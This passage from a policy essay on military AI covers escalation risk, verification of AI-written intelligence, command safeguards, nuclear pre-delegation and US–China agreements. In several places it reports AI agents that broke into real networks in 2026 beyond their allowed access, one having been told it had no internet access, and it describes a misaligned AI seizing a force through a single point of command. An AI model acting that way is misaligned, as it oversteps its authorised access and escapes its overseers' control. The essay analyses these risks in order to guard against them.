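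If AI cut the assessment from eight minutes to three, the leader would have 12 minutes instead of seven. But if officers saved that time by no longer comparing raw readings from separate sensors, they would lose the step that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. It would be safer to spend some of the saved time on a second assessment by people who have not seen the first. These people could also consider the political situation. Agahi notes that software may detect a launch well but lack the context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Petrov made such a judgement when he doubted that an attack would involve only five missiles.

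A government can gain much more time to decide by not planning to launch before the enemy's missiles land. It then no longer faces the 30-minute deadline or needs to set aside ten minutes for launching. But it may lose its land-based missiles, and perhaps its leader, before it can respond, so this works only for a country confident in its submarines and communications.

### Checking a claim before acting on it

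Most false intelligence gives staff more time to respond than a missile does, so they can check it if they know it needs checking. One proposal is to label AI-generated claims in reports. This would help against systems that shape what people believe, and it might have led someone to ask about the Chinese ship sooner.

Labelling whole documents as AI-assisted would soon be of little use, because officers use AI to tidy up so much of what they write. Suppose 2 reports in 100 contain a serious error, and the label appears on 95 per cent of the faulty reports and 90 per cent of the sound ones. A labelled report then has a 2.1 per cent chance of being faulty, barely above the 2 per cent rate for all reports. Now suppose analysts mark only claims that nobody has checked against the original document, and these marks appear in 60 per cent of faulty reports and 5 per cent of sound ones. A marked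 report then has about a 20 per cent chance of being faulty, which is high enough to deserve a commander's attention. Analysts would lose some of the time that AI saved them, because someone has to record where each claim came from. Commanders may also dismiss sound findings because they are marked.

A stronger rule would require independent confirmation before anyone uses force. It would also catch errors that people make without AI. The confirming officer would have to trace both reports to their origins, because two reports that rest on one chatbot's answer are a single source.

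Requiring a second source to confirm a threat takes time, and some real threats will go unanswered. If the first source detects 99 per cent of real threats and the second independently confirms 80 per cent of those, the force responds to only 79 per cent. That may be acceptable when the force can follow a ship for another day instead, but not when a crew is under missile attack, so the rule has to depend on how long the force can safely wait.

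### Pauses and limits on weapons

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. New York introduced them after the crash of October 1987. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index now normally stops all trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall stops it for the day. After the flash crash of 2010, regulators added breakers for individual shares.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants something similar for automated warfare. Its "escalation metric" could combine the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too quickly, AI systems on all sides would suspend or reduce offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening. The Center would rely on treaties to impose these pauses, since no authority can halt both armies.

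A country could adopt a more modest version alone. In the earlier example of two drone patrols answering each other's fire, one patrol could pause after its second reply. If the other patrol were only reacting, it would have nothing further to answer, and the accidental escalation would end.

An automatic pause could help a deliberate attacker. An enemy that knows the trigger can stay just below it, or can set it off on purpose and advance during the pause. The Center proposes refining the metric to detect subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion, and it accepts that they may sometimes lose a skirmish. A government might accept that risk on a quiet border but not when an enemy is landing troops. Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to exploit, but would also give a rival less reason to believe that a sudden pause was a safety measure.

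Many officers will object that a force that stops to check will lose to one that doesn't. They are right about missile defence, where a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives. It is less clear that a delay matters when a staff is compiling a target list days in advance or planning to board a merchant ship. A force could allow fast reactions within an existing fight but require a pause before anything new, such as firing across a border or attacking a different kind of target. Its commanders would still have to guess which acts the enemy regards as new, and they could guess wrongly, as NATO's planners did about cruise missiles in Bosnia.

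Limits on where, when and how fast a weapon may fire are easier to enforce. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request input from the operator. Such limits keep a first mistake from growing but don't prevent it. They also allow an enemy to escape by leaving the permitted area. If jamming disables a drone's navigation, the drone may be unable to locate the boundary.

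A cap on the rate of fire has a more serious weakness. If a battery may fire only four interceptors before someone approves more, ten incoming missiles could overwhelm it. The army could lift the cap for ballistic missiles and keep it for everything else, but then the cap would depend on the computer classifying targets correctly. The computer that misclassified the Tornado as a missile could also have classified it as a ballistic missile, which would have exempted it from the cap.

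AI agents need an equivalent limit on the computers they can reach. The 2026 break-ins showed that an instruction is not enough, since Claude had been told it had no internet access when it did. The network itself should block every address not on an approved list. This is a real drawback for a unit that wants an agent to explore unfamiliar enemy systems, because somebody has to approve each new network.

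### Tests before service and records afterwards

Testing can reveal a system's faults before an enemy encounters them. A test for escalation has to include an opponent that reacts, because two weapons that each behave sensibly alone can still provoke each other into escalating. Engineers don't have access to the enemy's software, so they would need several stand-ins that follow different rules. They can test language models by repeating the same question in different words and languages, and by checking whether prompts that reduced escalation in simulations still do so with the documents and tools that officers will use.

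Passing a test is limited evidence that a system is reliable. If a system completes 300 independent, realistic trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 100 uses. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers can run that many trials in simulation, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate.

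These safeguards take time. The directive calls for new testing when software changes and a new senior review when an autonomous weapon changes substantially, but Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release. To meet that deadline, testers would have to work much faster or test less. The Senate draft would give more of this work to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

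Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) also warned, in a letter about the update to the directive, that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, in the hope that an ally would then withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. Testing teams therefore need people who try to provoke mistakes, as well as people who check that the system works in ordinary conditions.

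Logs help after something has gone wrong. The Senate draft would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With such records, investigators of the Minab strike could establish what Maven displayed, and analysts could count how often AI produces false intelligence. Someone monitoring a log as it is written can also catch a misbehaving agent within minutes, though Anthropic and OpenAI both had records of their agents' break-ins long before they understood them.

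Detailed records are a target for spies, and a government that shows them to a rival to prove that a shot was accidental also reveals how its weapons work. People may also leave embarrassing events out of the records, as the Soviet submarine commanders did in 1962. American aviation has addressed this problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. An armed force could offer its analysts similar terms.

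### Working without the system

A force that can operate without its AI systems has less reason to panic when one fails or a supplier withdraws it. President Trump's memorandum addresses part of this problem by requiring contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. A contract may deter a company from switching off its product, but it will not restore a system after a faulty update or the destruction of a data centre.

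Manual skills fade without practice. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the subject back in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt GPS. Training like this takes time from other subjects and can seem pointless for years.

Staffing is the greater difficulty. In exercises, about 20 soldiers with Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. If Maven fails, those 20 soldiers can do roughly 1 per cent of the work by the old methods. An army could keep thousands of staff in reserve, at great expense, or plan to fight more slowly. Planning to fight more slowly is cheaper, but commanders must decide beforehand which operations would stop. Otherwise they will have to decide in the first minutes of an outage, when they may not know whether an enemy caused it.

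### Protecting the chain of command

Even a careful force can receive a forged or reckless order. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines what happens when machines replace the people who pass orders down. Officers and soldiers normally obey, but they can question an order that makes no sense, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. In a newer arrangement, one crewed aircraft directs several drones instead of human wingmen, who might have objected. If machines replaced every layer below the top, a hacker, an officer planning a coup or a misaligned AI system could take over much of the force from a single point.

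Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from the control of nuclear weapons. One is integrity of command, which means the force acts only on genuine orders. This requires cryptographic authentication and well-protected communications. It would protect against a forged video of a commander ordering an attack, but not against a genuine order based on a false report. It can also fail for ordinary reasons, as when the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was missing codes.

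Containment limits how much of the force one compromised part can control, and avoids weaknesses that the whole force shares. For example, 1,000 drones running the same software might have a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that sends them all across a border. If ten groups of 100 drones ran independent software with the same fault rate, the chance of half the force crossing in the same year would be negligible, but the chance of at least one group crossing would rise to nearly 10 per cent. Containment therefore makes a catastrophe much less likely but small incidents more frequent, and in a tense crisis even an incursion by 100 drones could be serious. The separate programs would also cost more to build and test.

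Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves. It can require more than one party to agree before the force acts, or allow subordinates to refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. It is the only one of Torges's safeguards that could stop a real commander from acting on a chatbot's mistake. Two copies of the same model would not count as two parties, because they would probably make the same mistake.

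During the Cuban crisis, Arkhipov's independence helped to restrain his captain, but Grechko and Garbuz used theirs to shoot down an American aircraft. This suggests that letting subordinates withhold force is less likely to cause escalation than letting them begin using it. Designers could therefore build machines that have only the right to withhold force, although a unit that wrongly refuses to fire may leave others undefended.

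Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which limits it. They would usually have to agree to the limit themselves. Competition makes agreement harder, because a government may feel it has to automate its forces once a rival has.

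## Agreements between states

A government is more willing to slow its forces down to check a machine's output if its rivals do the same. States have exchanged promises about military AI since 2022, but none is a treaty, and few cover the warnings and intelligence reports that lead people to use force.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

In a July 2022 paper for the conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States made the earliest joint promise to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" means that the promise covers the warning and analysis behind a launch order as well as the order itself. But the three governments did not define which actions are critical or how much involvement is enough, so an officer who reads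 a program's assessment aloud to the president could count as human involvement.

Two years later, China accepted a narrower promise. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's official summary repeated the point. The presidents did not mention the information used to make that decision. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the agreement was not prompted by fear that either country was about to hand over control. Both governments will therefore probably keep the promise, but it will change little.

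It also leaves out the countries that Horowitz expects to be most tempted by nuclear automation. A North Korean law of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. That could mean officers have standing orders to launch, rather than that a machine would do it.

Nuclear forces are adopting AI for analysis. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces described AI as integral to the command's mission because it helps interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Such use is compatible with the Lima promise as long as a person decides whether to launch. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is necessary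 but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable. Kimball wants the main nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally binding. He also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

### Promises about military AI in general

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November, covers decision-support systems and software that combines intelligence, as well as weapons. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed to test systems for clearly defined uses, train people to recognise a system's limits and avoid automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended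 ways. A force that followed these commitments would have been less likely to send aircraft after a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

The declaration is not legally binding, however, and nobody inspects the states that endorse it. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The American draft of February 2023 also included the three-power nuclear promise, but the United States removed it in the November revision.

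Summits on responsible military AI have also failed to keep the support of both the United States and China. China joined a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action, which restored the promise about informing and executing nuclear decisions. China attended but did not endorse it. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. The United States and China did not sign.

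UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and do not bind the states that vote for them. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among the opponents. A year later it voted 159 to 2 for a broader resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI. In 2025 more than 110 states backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. These votes show that most governments want limits, but the resolutions put little pressure on the few states whose systems could start a major war.

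### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, but their accounts of the agreement differed. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the White House spoke of addressing the risks of advanced AI, while China mentioned AI only vaguely, in a list with subjects such as counter-narcotics. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China published almost identical commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms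 both commitments.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not yet clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. An American official might therefore decide that a stray AI agent in a Chinese network is too minor to report, while a Chinese official regards it as an attack.

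Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account contained only the general principle that AI should stay "always under human control". Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

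Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on things that their officials do not write down. One reason for caution is that after the two presidents met in May 2026, the White House announced shared positions on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. EconoTimes reported in *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) that a meeting in Shenzhen, which President Vladimir Putin of Russia also attended, produced only general language on nuclear risks and no steps for carrying it out.

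Bessent also gave two versions of the promise in the same interview. One requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other requires it only for "major" actions. A boarding or a drone's first shot might not count as major until someone has died.

Even the broader version would not have covered the case of the Chinese ship, because people made every decision, unaware that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. To address that problem, a promise would have to cover how armed forces check AI-written intelligence before acting on it. The Political Declaration comes closest, but China has not endorsed it.

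### Rules for meetings at sea

In 2021, Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, whose ships and aircraft had been harassing one another for years. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

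The Incidents at Sea Agreement governed how the two sides' ships behaved when they met, but did not limit how many ships either side could have or where on the high seas they could sail. Captains had to stay clear of the other side's formations and signal their intentions with agreed codes. They could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. When something went wrong, the navies exchanged information through their attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. They also met every year to review complaints, mostly out of public view, and naval officers did much of the talking.

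John Lehman, the US navy secretary, observed in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the two countries had improved for part of that time, so the agreement was not the only reason for the decline. It also could not restrain a government that wanted a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

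An agreement on autonomous systems could adapt the same rules. Uncrewed vessels might have to carry a recognisable marking, keep a minimum distance from crewed ships, and turn away when they received an agreed signal. This would help with Deeks's example of an underwater vehicle that cannot interpret a warning shot, because engineers could program a standard response in advance. Each side might also name a duty officer for the other to call when a drone behaved strangely. The United States and China could extend the rules they agreed on in 2014 for encounters between their ships and aircraft.

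Governments would resist some of these measures. An enemy could exploit a signal that makes every drone turn away, so the signal would have to lapse in wartime, and the two sides could disagree about when a war had begun. Armed forces also like to keep secret how much autonomy a vessel has. A rule that applied to every uncrewed vessel would avoid that problem, since nobody would have to reveal whether a person was steering it remotely.

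### What outsiders can check

Arms control usually depends on things inspectors can count. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in early 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not a nuclear weapon without learning how it worked.

Software gives inspectors much less to count. A drone that needs an operator's approval to fire looks the same as one that does not, and an update can turn one into the other in minutes. Inspectors could more easily examine a physical part, such as a firing circuit that only a hand-operated switch can close. They could also watch an exercise, or supply their own scenarios for a sealed test that showed them only whether the weapon requested approval. But the host could install different software after they left. Software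 can also be written to detect a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test.

Records of a particular incident are more promising. A computer can turn any file into a short fingerprint, called a hash, that changes completely if someone alters a single character. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Suppose a navy computes a hash for every minute of its drones' logs and immediately sends the hashes to a rival or a neutral country. If a drone later fires by mistake, the navy can release only the minutes around the shot and keep the rest of the log secret. The rival can then check those minutes against the hashes to confirm that nobody rewrote them afterwards.

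This would prove the record's age but not its accuracy. A government planning an attack could falsify its drones' logs from the start, though it would have to prepare the false logs before it knew exactly what would happen. Hashes could therefore support an explanation that also fits other evidence, such as radar tracks, but could not prove it on their own.

Checking a promise about the use of AI in intelligence and advice would be harder still. To learn whether analysts verify a chatbot's claims, an outsider would need to see reports, sources and the questions staff typed, which are among governments' most closely guarded secrets. States could exchange training manuals or describe their rules for checking AI-written reports, but they could not easily show that analysts had followed those rules.

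### Are unverified promises empty?

Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for more than 15 years. A government that expected to gain from removing people from a decision could likewise promise human control and cheat.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement had no inspectors either, but it worked better because each navy could see violations for itself, such as another ship pointing its guns at one of its own. The need for inspectors therefore depends on whether rivals can observe what an agreement governs. They wouldn't need to see any software to enforce a rule that drones keep their distance, but a rule that a human approves each shot depends on trust or self-interest. Self-interest may be enough for nuclear launch, since few leaders want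 to give up that decision to a machine.

A communication channel can be useful even if neither side trusts the other. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the new hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet leaders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. They could check the message against the aircraft's movements, even though they could not inspect the pilots' orders.

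When a government says an attack was an accident, the actions it takes alongside that message matter more than the message. Suppose a drone has fired across a border, and the victim thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If governments call to explain after 90 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of deliberate attacks, a call raises the chance of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose an agreement also requires the caller to ground the rest of the patrol and release the log. If 90 per cent of governments would comply after an accident but only 10 per cent after a deliberate attack, compliance raises the chance to 90 per cent. The September announcement includes no such duties, so for now the new channel can offer little more than the call.

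A government may also refuse to talk during a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to the US defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore make a sensible case in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The annual naval meetings gave American and Soviet officers such a habit. Sceptics of verification have no good argument against regular talks, which cost little and reveal few secrets.

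### Where a channel could have helped

India's accidental launch of a missile into Pakistan in 2022 is the clearest case for requiring states to notify each other of such incidents. Pakistan needed to know within minutes that the launch was a mistake, but India reportedly did not use the hotline it had. A duty to notify might have led it to call. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a duty in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these created a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement on AI could cover a weapon that fires without authorisation, an agent that enters a foreign military network and a warning system that falsely reports an attack.

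For the Chinese ship, a channel would probably have been more useful after a boarding than before it. American commanders who believed the ship carried nuclear components would not have wanted to warn Beijing, because the crew could have thrown the cargo overboard. But if someone had died, Washington could have used the channel to admit quickly that the intelligence was wrong and offer to show how the mistake happened.

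A telephone call between governments would be too slow to interrupt two drone patrols that escalate within a minute, but it could stop commanders from sending reinforcements afterwards. Such a call also would not have helped the Ukrainian troops who lost Starlink near Beryslav, because the decision reportedly came from an American company and affected a friendly army.

A government can explain only the incidents it knows about, and even the developers of the AI agents that broke into real networks in 2026 discovered the break-ins late. If those agents had entered a Chinese defence network, Chinese officials could have used the channel to ask whether the intrusion was American, and American officials might have said no in good faith. To answer reliably, Washington would need developers to detect such break-ins and report them to the government within hours.

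## Who should hold the authority to escalate

A promise that a human will decide leaves open which human, and which smaller decisions a machine may make. Governments first faced this problem with nuclear weapons. They want the weapons to work whenever a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack, but never to go off by accident or without authority. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim often weaken the other.

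Suppose one officer can launch a missile alone. The officer has a 2 per cent chance of failing to carry out a valid order and a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without one. If two such officers must act together, and their errors are independent, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to one in a million. But they will carry out a valid order only 96 per cent of the time, instead of 98.

### Pre-delegation and Perimeter

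In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut off contact with him or left no time to consult him. The National Security Archive's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) describes the detailed orders that followed, which covered attacks on the United States and on major American forces abroad. If Soviet-led troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

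Eisenhower edited the drafts himself so that nobody would assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read the orders. Pre-delegation still had its main weakness. As Feaver and Geers point out, a commander who can launch without Washington will also be able to make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, even though the written conditions required an actual attack.

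Conditions written in advance can also go out of date. A plan from the 1960s provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. The two countries had by then become bitter rivals, so the United States might have destroyed one for an attack by the other. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond to only one of them and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some pre-delegation in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any remains.

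The Soviet Union automated part of the process for authorizing a nuclear launch with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Delegating Destruction*). Once someone had activated it, sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and the system could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Most accounts add that rockets would then have broadcast the launch order, but Horowitz notes disagreement about how Perimeter functioned and whether it was ever fully deployed. It may still exist in some form.

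If this account is right, Perimeter was an automated form of pre-delegation. Equipment triggered the transfer of authority to a person, who then decided whether to use it. That person would have known very little, however. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident and cut the lines to Moscow, the bunker might have received the same signals as after an American attack.

### Competing claims to authority

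Some argue that political leaders alone should decide whether to escalate. They reason that escalation puts a whole country at risk for a political purpose, that leaders understand this purpose best, and that the public can hold them to account. The law article *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* supports part of this argument, observing that lower officials are generally less sensitive to the full range of foreign policy concerns. But this works only if leaders can be reached in time and choose well. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, and *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) argues for a law requiring deliberation first.

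The argument for giving commanders narrow authority in self-defence holds only if attacks come too fast for consultation, someone can describe the triggering conditions beforehand, and a mistaken response will do limited harm. It is strongest for defensive weapons. Commanders of American nuclear air-defence missiles had only minutes to stop a bomber, and the missiles would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada, so a mistaken shot was less likely to provoke Moscow than a strike on Soviet soil. Feaver and Geers apply the same reasoning to cyberattacks, where blocking malicious code is much safer than striking back.

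A few strategists want machines to guarantee nuclear retaliation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own Dead Hand. Supporters of such systems fear that hypersonic or stealthy missiles could kill leaders before they respond, and think an enemy certain of retaliation would not attack. Their argument also requires that the machine almost never launch by mistake, which is much harder to defend. If the system halved the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it would prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average, and a single false launch in that time would cancel the benefit. To be 95 per cent confident that false launches were rarer than one in 2,000 years, testers would need about 6,000 years of faultless operation.

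Another proposal is for legislatures to set limits in advance, when nobody is under attack. This assumes that lawmakers can foresee the important cases and will learn what the armed forces are building.

Companies, and even AI models, might also have a say in escalation decisions. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) treats the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a contest over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits on machines in war. A company can claim a say because it knows its product's weaknesses, but Musk's decisions over Ukraine suggest that this knowledge does not make it a good judge of a foreign crisis. For models, having a say would mean being allowed to refuse plainly illegal orders, as Torges suggests.

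A right to refuse illegal orders works only if the model can recognise them. An order to shoot prisoners is illegal on its face, but whether it is legal to board a ship may depend on the ship's nationality, its cargo and whether there is a war, and the person giving the order may be the model's only source for these facts. A right to refuse is a useful last defence against atrocities, but it can't replace a decision about whether to risk a war.

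### Are automated threats more believable?

The risk of suicide would not deter a machine from carrying out a nuclear threat. To test whether this makes a threat more effective, Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders.

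In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they supported crossing it.

| Participants | Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for crossing Putin's line |
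|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

In the first study, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 per cent when Putin would decide. The second study left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which made the difference between the versions less stark. Each member of Parliament read both versions in random order.

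The politicians' answers are puzzling, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to one. The study did not test either explanation. Its design also removed the need to convince an enemy that the system existed and was switched on. A real government would have to do this, and an enemy that suspected a bluff might be less willing to back down.

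An automated threat can be more believable than a leader's and still make nuclear use more likely. Suppose the other side defies a leader's threat 50 per cent of the time and a machine's threat 41 per cent of the time, in line with the nine-point difference among the politicians. If the leader would carry out the threat after 10 per cent of refusals and the machine after 90 per cent, the overall chance of nuclear use is 5 per cent with the leader and about 37 per cent with the machine.

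These figures leave out false alarms. In the first study, participants thought an accidental launch was over 13 percentage points more likely with automation, and this fear may have made some of them want to back down. Schelling's brinkmanship requires that a concession remove the danger, but a faulty machine might launch even after one. The members of Parliament did not think automation made accidents more likely, so leaders may be less wary of such systems than the public.

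### Can a president delegate war to a machine?

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which it last did in 1942, according to the Karsh Institute. *Delegating War Powers* (2024) finds that presidents fought every major American war of the previous sixty years under authority that Congress had given them. Presidents have also delegated some of their own authority. Eisenhower gave some to his commanders, and more recent delegations let officers launch offensive cyber operations without asking for approval.

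Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, argues that an autonomous defence system may be one more delegation of this kind. UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* gives the example of a program that answers a cyberattack on military bases by setting off hidden code that physically damages the attacker's equipment. The argument runs as follows:

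1. An automatic response of this kind can start a war.
2. A leader who lets a machine judge when to respond has handed over part of the decision to go to war.
3. A country's laws restrict who may make that decision and who may delegate it.

A government should establish its legal authority before it switches the system on. Deeks worries that delegation can weaken civilian command, produce acts the president did not intend, and hide who really decided. She wants Congress to pass laws that ensure strong oversight.

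A president's lawyers could dispute the second step by arguing that the president made the decision when approving the program, just as a commander does when laying a minefield. That argument is convincing for a simple rule, such as shooting down missiles within a set distance of a ship, but much less so if the program has to identify hostile intent, because the president can't know in advance what it will classify as hostile. Presidents also have widely accepted authority to repel sudden attacks, so Deeks's concern is greatest for systems that strike back at another country.

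Congress would have to act before an AI system capable of escalating a conflict entered service. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, but two automated systems could start a war in minutes. Secrecy makes early oversight difficult. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) discusses how hard it is to hold anyone accountable for AI whose workings are obscure when the government also keeps its use secret. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* found that Congress, and sometimes even the president, did not know the full range of existing delegations. Giving the relevant committees a classified list of delegations, rather than publishing a register, would avoid helping enemies.

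Congress has already stated a policy on nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act calls for keeping a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The section concerns the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false machine warning could still comply with it. The law therefore guards against a machine that launches by itself but not against one that misleads the president.

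### A duty of care before using force

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. The Charter has no rule for a state that honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. On a strict reading, the state's response is unlawful, however careful the state was. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree.

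In a policy brief collected by Erskine (2025) in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Deeks concludes that an AI error in the use of force will probably be unlawful unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse. The law is unsettled, and few governments have said what standard they accept.

If a country's armed underwater drones mistook two foreign warships passing lawfully through its waters for attackers and sank them, this standard would require the government to show that it had used good data, tested the drones in realistic conditions and protected them from tampering. A careful government would also have tested them against other automated systems. If its drones and a rival's had provoked each other, it could hardly call this unforeseeable, because specialists have warned of it for years. The duty should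 cover intelligence too. A government that seized a ship because of an unchecked chatbot report would struggle to call its mistake reasonable.

The standard has a practical advantage, because a state that can explain what care it took gives its victim a better reason to accept that the attack was a mistake. Deeks also suggests that rivals may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, and therefore recommends against replacing people with machines that are no more accurate than they are.

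### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

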